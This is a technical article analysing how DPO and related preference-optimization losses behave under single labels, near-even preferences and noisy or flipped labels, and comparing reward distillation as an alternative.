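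A larger $\beta$ also can't correct a label that goes against the majority preference. If the single vote on the near-even pair went to the less popular summary, training still moves the policy towards that summary, but less far. This may partly explain why raising $\beta$ generally didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiments with artificial noise.

### Early stopping and shared parameters

Early stopping keeps every margin finite, but it stops training on all pairs at the same time. Suppose the near-even and clear pairs each have one label, which matches the majority's choice, and don't affect each other during training. They follow the same loss curve, so they have the same margin when training stops. If that margin is 2.20, it implies a 90% preference for both pairs. This is right for the clear pair, but the true figure for the near-even pair is 55%.

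Choosing when to stop training is harder because some pairs of responses are worded more alike than others. In the bag-of-words model, the winner's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping must trade off degeneration on similar pairs against underfitting on more distinct ones. Nath and colleagues call early stopping and a lower learning rate ad hoc remedies.

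Shared parameters weaken the proof more, because a real language model has no separate parameter for each response. If it can't distinguish one pair from many others like it, conflicting labels across those pairs have the same effect as repeated labels on a single pair. For example, suppose half the pairs are near-even, half are clear, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. The labels would favour the first response 72.5% of the time, and the best common margin would be 0.97. That margin is finite, but it is too large for the near-even pairs and too small for the clear ones.

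The amount of averaging depends on how easily the model can memorise individual pairs. Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are fairly realistic because policies can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs. Sharing can also cause harm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example with a restricted set of possible policies and a small $\beta$, in which DPO wrongly infers high rewards for responses outside the dataset and lowers the probability of the preferred responses inside it.

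DPO's margins can grow without limit even without the assumption that no response appears twice. Suppose annotators rank three responses to a prompt as A, B and C, from best to worst, and the dataset contains all three resulting pairs. B wins one comparison and loses another, but the labels don't conflict, so all three margins can still grow without limit. As they do, the probability of B relative to A goes to zero, even though B beat C. Only conflicting labels, such as one from a second annotator who prefers C to A, would keep the margins finite.

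The argument shows that the DPO loss permits degenerate policies, but it doesn't prove that every DPO run produces one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still summarised DPO as "simple, overfit-prone".

### Does evenness itself cause the failure?

Nath and colleagues apply this argument to near-even pairs in their Lemma 1. In part (a), they state that DPO gives the two responses in such a pair equal implicit rewards and so underfits the preference distribution. In part (b), they state that if near-even pairs are rare and DPO estimates the preference as 1, the ratio between the two responses goes to infinity. They add in part (c) that the probabilities of the losing responses go to zero and all the probability moves to other responses.

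The equal rewards in part (a) are correct under the Bradley–Terry model. If people split evenly, the log odds are zero, so the margin between the rewards should be zero too. For the 11-to-9 pair, rounding the margin from 0.20 to zero would raise the average loss by only 0.005. Nath and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that an ideal Bradley–Terry model should assign equal rewards to such responses. "Underfitting" would be accurate if the policy missed a real difference, but an even split is no evidence of one.

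"Underfitting" has a different meaning in Azar and colleagues' discussion of RLHF. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) reports their view that an underfitted reward model helps regularise the policy. A reward model that keeps the margin finite on unanimous data is underfitting in this sense, and the effect is beneficial.

Nath and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradients nearly vanish on near-even pairs because the two implicit rewards are about equal. But when the margin between those rewards is zero, the update still has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.10 for a pair that the policy already orders correctly by a margin of 2.20. Unless an opposing label cancels the update, the margin starts to grow from zero.

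Parts (b) and (c) concern that single-label case. Their proof follows Fisch and colleagues, with disjoint pairs and one recorded winner per pair. The rarity of near-even pairs doesn't matter, because each margin goes to infinity independently of the others. The result would be the same if all the pairs were near-even or all were clear. Part (a) describes the fit to the true preference probabilities, while (b) and (c) describe the fit to one draw from them, so the lemma doesn't show DPO underfitting and overfitting the same data.

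Overfitting does more harm when preferences are nearly even. Suppose that training stops when the policy implies a 99% preference for the response favored by the single recorded label on each pair. The average loss on a new annotator's label would be 2.28 for the near-even pair and 0.84 for the clear pair, compared with 0.69 and 0.33 under the correct margins. The loss is higher on the near-even pair because a new annotator contradicts the recorded label 49.5% of the time, compared with 18% on the clear pair.

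### When the best reward and the most preferred policy differ

Nath and colleagues' second argument against Bradley–Terry methods doesn't depend on having few labels. They adapt an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) that has three possible responses. People prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability 9/10, $y_3$ to $y_1$ with probability 2/3, and $y_2$ to $y_3$ with probability 9/11. Rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$ for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ fit all three probabilities exactly.

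The example allows only policies that give $y_1$ twice the probability of $y_2$. At one extreme, a policy mixes $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. At the other, it always chooses $y_3$. The mixture has an average reward of $\frac{1}{3}\log 9$, or 0.73, and $y_3$ has a reward of $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the mixture maximises reward. But people prefer $y_3$ to a response drawn from the mixture with probability

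$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 0.505$$

The policy that people prefer is therefore not the one with the highest reward. Nath and colleagues call the amount by which the preference probability exceeds one half the preference gap, which here is about 0.005. The two policies differ because rewards are log odds, so the 9/10 preference for $y_2$ counts for slightly more than three times as much reward as the 2/3 preference for $y_3$. That is just enough to make up for choosing $y_2$ only a third of the time.

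The restriction on the policies is essential because, without it, $y_2$ has the highest reward and also beats both other responses. Nath and colleagues relate the restriction to a KL penalty with a reference policy that favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ by two to one, but such a penalty wouldn't enforce that ratio. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of $y_2$ against $y_1$ by 9, so $y_2$ would become 4.5 times as likely as $y_1$.

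Nath and colleagues then set the probability that people prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$ to 1/2 and leave the other preferences unchanged. The probability of preferring $y_3$ to the mixture rises to $\frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{6} = \frac{11}{18}$. The gap is now $\frac{11}{18} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{18}$, or 0.111, which is about 22 times as large as before. (The paper prints the fraction as 4/18 but gives the correct decimal.) They attribute the increase to the near-even pair.

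However, the change also makes the preferences inconsistent, because under Bradley–Terry the other two preferences still imply that 9/11 of people prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$. Two further cases separate the effect of the even split from the effect of the inconsistency. The third row below replaces the even split with a clear preference in the wrong direction, and the fourth keeps the even split but makes the preferences consistent. The first three rows keep the rewards at 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, as Nath and colleagues do.

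| $y_2$ over $y_1$ | $y_3$ over $y_1$ | $y_3$ over $y_2$ | Fits Bradley–Terry | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2/3 | 2/11 | yes | 0.005 |
| 9/10 | 2/3 | 1/2 | no | 0.111 |
| 9/10 | 2/3 | 9/11 | no | 0.217 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | yes | 0 |

The largest gap occurs without any near-even pair. In the last row, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have equal rewards, so $y_3$ earns three times as much as the mixture, and people also prefer it. The same holds for any consistent set in which $y_2$ and $y_3$ are exactly even and both beat $y_1$. The inconsistency causes the larger gap in this example, and the even split matters only because it conflicts with the other two preferences.

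### How the choice of comparisons changes the rewards

When no rewards fit all the preferences, the best-fitting rewards depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. The next table shows this by refitting the rewards, which were fixed until now, to the inconsistent preferences with an even split between $y_2$ and $y_3$. The fit assumes many labels on each included pair and sets the reward for $y_1$ to zero.

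| Comparisons in the data | Reward of $y_2$ | Reward of $y_3$ | Policy with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ with $y_2$, and $y_1$ with $y_3$ | 2.20 | 0.69 | the mixture |
| all three pairs equally often | 1.47 | 1.12 | always $y_3$ |
| $y_1$ with $y_2$, and $y_2$ with $y_3$ | 2.20 | 2.20 | always $y_3$ |

When all three pairs are equally common, the policy with the highest reward is also the one people prefer, and the gap of 0.111 disappears. The gap reported in the paper appears only when the data mostly leave out the near-even comparison between $y_2$ and $y_3$.

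A fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the other responses in the data, but not necessarily its win rate in each pairing. Munos and colleagues state the general result, and Nath and colleagues prove a version of it. In the data, $y_2$ wins 90% of its comparisons with $y_1$ and 50% with $y_3$, while the model gives 81% and 59%. Both average 70% when all three pairs are equally common. If the dataset contained more comparisons between $y_2$ and $y_1$, the average in the data would rise more than the model's, so the rewards would have to change for the two to match again.

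DPO maximises the same likelihood, so its implicit rewards depend on the data in the same way. Munos and colleagues avoid this dependence by training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer, without scoring each separately. When each prompt has only two responses, a finite difference in reward can exactly match any split of votes that isn't unanimous. A single label is always unanimous, so the problem in such a dataset with one label per pair is that each pair has too few votes.

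## Correcting for noise inside the DPO loss

The simplest way to handle noisy labels in DPO is to change only the loss, without adding a reward model. Some methods apply the same correction to every pair, while others try to identify the labels that are likely to be wrong.

### Conservative DPO and IPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. The developer picks a flip rate $e$, and each label then counts as a fraction $1-e$ of a vote for the recorded winner and a fraction $e$ of a vote for the loser. If $m$ is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser, the loss is

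$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, so the loss on a single label is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$. With $e = 0.1$, this is $\log 9$, or 2.20. Training no longer drives the margin to infinity, but the target is 2.20 for both example pairs. That happens to be correct for the clear pair but is about 11 times too large for the near-even one. If the label went to the less popular summary, the target is a margin of 2.20 in favor of that summary.

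IPO, which uses the preference probability instead of its log odds, also has a finite target margin. Chowdhury and colleagues write its loss as $(m - \tfrac12)^2$, so the target is 0.5 for every label.

In both IPO and cDPO, $\beta$ determines where the policy ends up, unlike in DPO on a single label. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by $e^{5}$, or about 148, while cDPO's multiplies them by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. These figures don't rank the methods, because developers can tune $\beta$ separately for each loss.

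A finite margin also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the three-word model from the previous section, IPO's target at $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the probability of "brief summary" from 11% to 7% and gives "brief brief" a probability of 84%.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels. With $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, theirs is

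$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the correct label favours the first response. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-e$, giving the loss $L_{\text{rDPO}}(m)$, and reversed with probability $e$, giving $L_{\text{rDPO}}(-m)$. When we average the two losses, weighted by these probabilities, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel and leave $\ell(m)$, the DPO loss on the correct label. Robust DPO is therefore unbiased at every margin if $e$ is right.

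Conservative DPO (cDPO) is biased because flips pull the observed preference towards one half, and smoothing pulls it further. Flipping 10% of the labels on the clear pair leaves 82% favouring the first summary. With many labels, minimising the cDPO loss at $e = 0.1$ gives a preference of 76%, while robust DPO recovers the true 90%.

The average says little about a single label, however. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the robust loss simplifies to

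$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m$$

At $e = 0.1$ the second term is $-0.125m$. The loss on one label is 0.69 at a margin of 0, −0.17 at 2.20 and −12.5 at 100, and it keeps falling without bound as the margin grows. Robust DPO in effect inverts the flip formula. For a single label, whose observed share is 1, this gives a preference of $(1-0.1)/(1-0.2)$, or 112.5%, which no margin can produce.

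When labels are not repeated, robust DPO therefore makes DPO's problem worse. The previous section followed $h$, the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds, under small updates at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO raised $h$ to about 46, and to 92 after a hundred times more training. Robust DPO at $e = 0.1$ raises it to about 145 and 12,500 after the same amounts of training, because the slope never falls below 0.125.

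The next table gives the margin that minimises each loss, with $e = 0.1$ for the two methods that use it.

| Loss | One label | 11 of 20 labels | 18 of 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Conservative DPO | 2.20 | 0.16 | 1.52 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Robust DPO | infinite, loss unbounded below | 0.25 | infinite |

When 18 of 20 labels favor the first summary, the robust correction treats the other two as flips and the preference as unanimous. This can happen even when $e$ is right. If 10% of labels on the clear pair are flipped, at least 18 of 20 labels will favor the first summary 27% of the time.

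Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their guarantees by assuming limits on the size of the policy's parameters and on the score it can give any response, which together cap every margin. Their bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function for margins within the cap. For caps of 2.20, 4.60 and 9.21, $1/\gamma$ is about 11, 102 and 10,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the cap rises.

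The bound also grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. It is informative when pairs greatly outnumber parameters, so that conflicting labels on similar pairs constrain one another. Fisch and colleagues' proof about DPO instead assumes a separate parameter for each response. In practice, early stopping has to provide the cap that the theorem assumes.

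Even under these assumptions, flips make data less informative. Robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

### Results with a single flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews written by GPT-2 large. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they dropped pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the same noisy labels, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

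Differences in target margins may explain much of this ranking. If the policy averages over similar pairs, where 60% of labels favour the better review, the target margin is 0.41 for DPO, 0.10 for IPO, 0.08 for cDPO at $e = 0.4$, and infinite for robust DPO. The losses with larger targets earned more reward, and a lower $\beta$ might have helped cDPO and IPO earn as much. An infinite target is harmless here because the classifier's ordering is certain and every remaining pair has a clear winner.

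The experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, where the flip rate is unknown, used $e = 0.1$ for both robust DPO and cDPO because that value worked best for robust DPO. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same order in *CompassDPO*, where they trained four models on about 27,000 safety comparisons without adding label flips. On Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 82.1% for robust DPO, 70.2% for IPO, 69.2% for DPO and 59.5% for cDPO. One safety classifier rated 6.6% of the robust DPO model's responses unsafe, compared with 26.6% for DPO and 37.9% for cDPO. Robust DPO beat DPO on all four models, perhaps because it corrected natural label errors, or because a stronger push towards the recorded winner helps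 when one response is plainly safer.

### Flip rates that depend on the example

A different loss follows from the same assumption about flips. Instead of correcting the DPO loss, one can maximise the probability of the recorded label after a possible flip:

$$L(m) = -\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, because its average differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. But if $e$ is right and there are enough labels, the loss is minimized at the correct preference, so the bias in its value does no harm. On a single label, the loss has no finite minimizer, but it is bounded below.

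The main difference from robust DPO is how strongly each label affects the policy. The table gives the weight of an update towards the recorded winner at $e = 0.1$.

| Current margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Maximum likelihood with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

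In the first row, the policy strongly contradicts the label. Robust DPO makes its largest update here, while the likelihood loss treats the label as a probable flip and gives it almost no weight. Down-weighting the label helps if the policy is right, but if the policy is wrong, the label barely corrects it. DRDO, by contrast, gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the policy.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which uses this likelihood with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the length of the responses, their probability under the policy and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. If the predicted rate exceeds one half, the update reverses direction, which never happens with a single flip rate below one half.

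Their experiments used UltraFeedback pairs with a score difference above 0.5. A simulated noise model flipped a pair's label whenever its predicted flip probability was above 0.8. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the percentage of clean test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly, and the win rate is against the supervised starting model, with GPT-4o as judge. ROPO, described below, gives each pair its own weight.

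| Method | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 20% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 75.2 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 56.1 |
| Robust DPO | 74.0 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| ROPO | 75.8 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 50.3 |
| FA-DPO | 78.8 | 78.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |

The simulation favours FA-DPO. Nearly all the wrong labels fall in one region of the feature space, so no single flip rate describes them, and a logistic model generated the flips, which FA-DPO also uses a logistic model to detect. Xu and colleagues made this harder by restricting FA-DPO to the length features. Even so, its accuracy was no lower with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, which suggests that the pattern of flips was easy to learn. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow a pattern.

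With no added flips, the advantage mostly disappeared. On Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, FA-DPO ordered 73.1% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but their win rates were nearly equal, at 66.9% for FA-DPO and 67.0% for DPO. Win rates in this experiment were also erratic. DPO's win rate fell to 56.4% at 20% flips and rose to 64.7% at 30%, while its accuracy fell steadily.

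### Down-weighting suspect pairs

Other methods give suspicious labels less weight without modelling what causes labels to flip. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), *ROPO* (2024) learns a weight for each pair and can discard a label but not reverse it. Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), guards against the worst case among datasets close to the recorded one and uses one setting for the whole dataset. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Dr. DPO had a win rate of 82.5% on Llama-3-8B, slightly above robust DPO, and 88.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 82.7% for robust DPO.

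Liu and colleagues' own method, CompassDPO, limits the influence of pairs with very high losses. After 30% of training, it also mixes some of the reversed loss into the loss for the few pairs that the policy contradicts most. Its win rates on the same two models were 84.0% and 90.2%.

Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. A label with $w = 1$ has the ordinary DPO loss, and a label with $w = 0$ counts as the opposite preference. Training starts with a DPO fit, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. Luo and colleagues report that the method's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and that it stayed above the win rate of DPO trained on clean labels.

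They also prove a limit on detecting flips. Suppose we know a pair's true margin $m$ and that its single label is equally likely to be flipped or not. The best possible test still errs with probability $1/(1+\exp(|m|))$, which is 10% on the clear pair and 45% on the near-even one. Finding every flip among $n$ pairs requires margins of about $\log n$. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2, which means that 9,999 people in 10,000 would prefer the same response.

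A realistic flip rate makes individual labels harder to judge. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first summary in the clear pair, and 10% of labels are flipped. A label for the second summary is then equally likely to be a flip or a sincere minority vote, since $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times 0.9$. Reversing all such labels would make the 90% preference look unanimous. This may be one reason a method that reverses labels can beat DPO on clean data, since a policy that follows the majority more strongly gets a higher win rate.

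Label flips may also be deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. Its defence removes or down-weights the pairs whose reversal would change the training gradient most, whether or not their labels look wrong.

### Soft labels and ties

If several people label a pair, a developer can train on the share $s$ who chose the first response. The loss is then the average DPO loss over the repeated labels, so soft labels of 0.55 and 0.90 give the two example pairs their correct margins. Conservative DPO uses the same loss with $s = 1-e$ for every recorded winner. The benefit comes from the extra votes, so it isn't available with one label per pair. With two votes, $s$ can only be 0, one half or 1, and if the votes are unanimous, again no finite margin minimizes the loss.

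The loss can treat ties in two ways. A soft label of one half pulls the two responses' implicit rewards together, which suits a pair that annotators judged to be equally good. Luo and colleagues' model instead gives a tie a reliability of one half, which makes the recorded label equally probable at every margin, so the pair has no effect on the policy. This suits a forced choice that carries no information. Luo and colleagues also describe PLC-DPO, a 2026 method that uses the policy's margin to estimate whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

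### When ordinary losses tolerate flips

Random flips sometimes do little damage even without a correction. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. The theory assumes two clusters of prompts with opposite preferred answers and a limited number of training steps. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones within each cluster, so if the clusters are compact and far apart, the policy orders almost all new pairs correctly until the flip rate comes close to one half. For less distinct clusters, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, the same factor as for robust DPO.

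They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Anthropic's sets of statements about model behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaging over ten runs. In the model's internal representation, the means of the agreeing and disagreeing statements were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Under all three losses, accuracy held at higher flip rates on the first behaviour than on the second. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated both sets less well and was less robust.

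The experiments support this trend better than the theorem does. The theorem's version for uncertain labels requires half the angle between the clusters to have a cosine below 0.2 and a tangent of at most $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Both conditions can hold only if $N$ exceeds about 26 billion. The results also concern only how two responses are ranked, so they don't show whether the margins are accurate or whether the policy would write good text. Im and Li leave noise-corrected losses to future work.

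### What each method needs to know

| Method | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Conservative and robust DPO | one flip rate for the dataset |
| IPO | a value of $\beta$, which sets how far the policy's odds move to reach the target margin of 0.5 |
| FA-DPO | features that predict where annotators make mistakes |
| ROPO | a limit on how much data to discard |
| Distributionally robust DPO | how far the true data may differ from the recorded data |
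| Luo and colleagues' method | a threshold for contradiction, and a first DPO fit that is mostly right |
| Soft labels | several votes per pair, or another estimate of the split |

The flip rate is hard to set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 0.05 to 0.2 for robust DPO, while *ROPO* cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise, though that figure may include many sincere votes on close pairs. Overestimating the rate is risky. If the true rate on the clear pair is 10% and the developer sets 20%, robust DPO's target becomes infinite, even with unlimited labels. If the developer sets 5%, the target is 1.78 instead of the correct 2.20.

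Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the assumed flip rate by cross-validation. Uniform flips in the held-out labels lower every policy's measured accuracy but preserve their ranking, so cross-validation can find a setting that orders pairs well. It doesn't identify the true flip rate, and flips that depend on the example can change the ranking.

Even a correct flip rate wouldn't show which pairs people are almost evenly split on. When the split is exactly even, uniform flips leave it unchanged, so there is nothing to correct. But a single label on such a pair gets the same target as a label on a pair with a clear preference. Stable disagreement between groups is a different problem. If 11 people always prefer short summaries and 9 always prefer detailed ones, a method that learns the majority's taste may treat the other 9 votes as errors and discard or reverse them.

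None of these losses can represent a cycle either, because each still assigns every response a single implicit reward.

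## Distilling an explicit reward into the policy

When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss cannot distinguish a near-even pair from a clear one. A reward model trained on the whole dataset sometimes can, because it scores each response using what it has learned from similar ones. Reward distillation freezes this reward model, called the teacher, and trains the policy to reproduce the differences between the teacher's scores.

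### The squared loss

Fisch and colleagues use a squared error. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, let $\Delta r = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ be the teacher's margin and $m = \hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)$ the margin between the policy's implicit rewards. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\big[(\Delta r - m)^2\big]$$

As in DPO, the partition function cancels, and $m$ is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$. The loss is zero when $m = \Delta r$. If the policy overshoots this target, the next update moves $m$ back toward $\Delta r$.

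Suppose the teacher has learned the correct margin of 0.20 for the near-even pair. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss reaches zero when the policy's log-odds of writing the first summary rather than the second exceed the reference policy's by $0.20/0.1$, or about 2.0. This multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so if the reference gives both summaries the same probability, the policy splits 88 to 12 in favour of the first. DPO with one label has no finite target for this pair, and if that label went to the less popular summary, DPO pushes the policy towards it. Distillation still favours the first summary by the same factor, provided that the teacher's margin is right.

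On the clear pair, a teacher margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion at the same $\beta$. Distillation keeps the difference between the two pairs, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a low $\beta$.

The loss contains no preference label, so the order of the two responses doesn't matter, and developers can train on pairs that nobody has labelled. Scoring existing responses is also much faster than generating new ones. The teacher can be larger than the policy and doesn't have to be a Bradley–Terry model.

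IPO is a special case in which the "teacher" gives every winner a reward of 1 and every loser a reward of 0, so the target margin is 1 for every pair. (The previous section's target of 0.5 differs only in the scaling of $\beta$.) Equal targets can contradict one another. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO with a target of 0.5 puts A ahead of C by 1.0. A third label in which A beats C is more evidence for A, but adding it shrinks the gap to 0.67 because IPO's target for that pair is also 0.5. Fisch and colleagues prove this for chains of any length. A teacher's margins come from one score per response, so its margin for A over C is always the sum of its margins for A over B and B over C, and the policy can match all three.

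### What Theorem 1 requires

Fisch and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the policy with the lowest distillation loss also maximises the usual RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty. They assume that the reward is finite and deterministic, that the reference policy gives every possible response nonzero probability, and that the loss is minimised over all possible policies. The training pairs must also cover every prompt and every pair of possible responses.

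The proof starts with the optimal policy for the RLHF objective. Its implicit margins equal the reward differences, so its distillation loss is zero on every pair. Any other policy with zero loss must match the optimal policy's probability ratio for every pair of responses. Because each policy's probabilities sum to 1, matching ratios make the two policies identical.

No real dataset meets the coverage condition. Suppose a dataset contains only the near-even pair, and the reference policy gives each of its two summaries a probability of 0.4 and all other responses together 0.2. The table shows two policies with zero distillation loss at $\beta = 0.1$.

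| | First summary | Second summary | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Policy 1 | 70.5% | 9.5% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 0.88% | 0.12% | 99% |

Both policies have the correct ratio between the summaries, but the second almost never writes either of them. A distilled policy can therefore be degenerate even though distillation rules out an infinite ratio between winner and loser. Fisch and colleagues' Proposition 6 has the same limitation. It gives the optimal probability of the loser for a single pair, but it holds the winner's probability fixed, so it can't show what that probability will be after training.

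The bag-of-words model from earlier shows how training could reach such a policy. Gradient descent on the distillation loss changes the same two word weights as DPO, so it produces the same policy at any given margin. When the clear pair reaches its correct margin of 2.20, "brief summary" therefore still has almost no probability.

The proof does not need complete coverage. If the data link A to B and B to C, they also determine the ratio between A and C, so a chain through all the responses would be enough. Even such a chain is unattainable for a language model, but sampling and scoring more unlabelled pairs determines more of the ratios.

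### When distillation and DPO agree

If the dataset contained all 20 votes on each example pair, a reward model fitted to them would learn the same margins that DPO learns directly. Both methods would then have the same optimal policy, so using an accurate reward model would not improve it.

Distillation and DPO differ when each pair has one label. A reward model with a separate parameter for every response would have the same problem as DPO, since its loss has the same form, and the policy would copy whatever margin the reward model had reached when its training stopped. Any advantage of distillation has to come from the reward model, either because it averages over similar pairs or because its developers regularised it. Fisch and colleagues point out that an explicit reward model is easy to regularise, and that doing so need not limit the policy in the same way.

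The two losses also penalize errors differently. Overshooting the correct margin by 1 adds 0.115 to the average DPO loss on the near-even pair and 0.035 on the clear pair, but it adds 1 to the distillation loss on either pair. The difference matters when the policy can't fit every pair. In the earlier example, where near-even and clear pairs are equally common and the policy can't tell them apart, DPO settles on a margin of 0.97, which implies the correct average preference of 72.5%. Distillation settles on 1.20, the average of the two teacher margins, which implies a preference of 77%.

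### Pessimism over several reward models

A teacher may be wrong, and a policy that matches it exactly will copy its errors. Fisch and colleagues therefore consider a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable one:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, r(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

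Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes constant differences between the models' scores. If $\mathcal{S}$ is small, it may contain no good model, but a very large $\mathcal{S}$ will contain some model that penalises any given change, which keeps the policy close to the reference.

Their Theorem 2 simplifies this problem. Each reward model in the set has its own optimal policy, and according to the theorem, the pessimistic solution is the one of these policies with the lowest forward KL divergence from the reference, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Forward KL averages over responses drawn from the reference, rather than from the policy as the usual RLHF penalty does, so it becomes large when the policy almost stops producing responses that the reference often produces.

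The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is not generally valid for a finite set of reward models. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. One reward model scores the first summary 0.20 higher, and the other scores the second 0.20 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two optimal policies split 88 to 12 and 12 to 88. The theorem selects one of them, but each scores −0.11 on the pessimistic objective because the other reward model gives a lower score to the summary it favors. The reference policy scores 0. The theorem holds if the set also includes every weighted average of its members. In this example, that adds a model that scores both summaries equally, and its optimal policy is the reference policy.

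Fisch and colleagues train on a relaxed version of the problem:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r, \pi_\theta) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

For each small batch of examples, the minimum selects the reward model that the policy already matches best. At the start of training every implicit margin is zero, so the best match is the model with the smallest margins on that batch. This makes the first updates conservative when the reward models disagree about how strong a preference is.

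The KL term helps even with a single teacher. Fisch and colleagues' Proposition 4 shows that adding it amounts to being pessimistic over all reward functions whose margins are close to the teacher's. The KL term also addresses the coverage problem. The first policy in the table above has a forward KL divergence of 0.35 from the reference, and the second has 3.5. For a fixed ratio between the summaries, the divergence is lowest when their combined probability stays at the reference's 80%.

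Their measurements agree with this. They compared training runs with and without the KL term, for both distillation and DPO. With the term, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fell less, even though they computed it on samples from the reference policy and not on the preference data.

### Four variants
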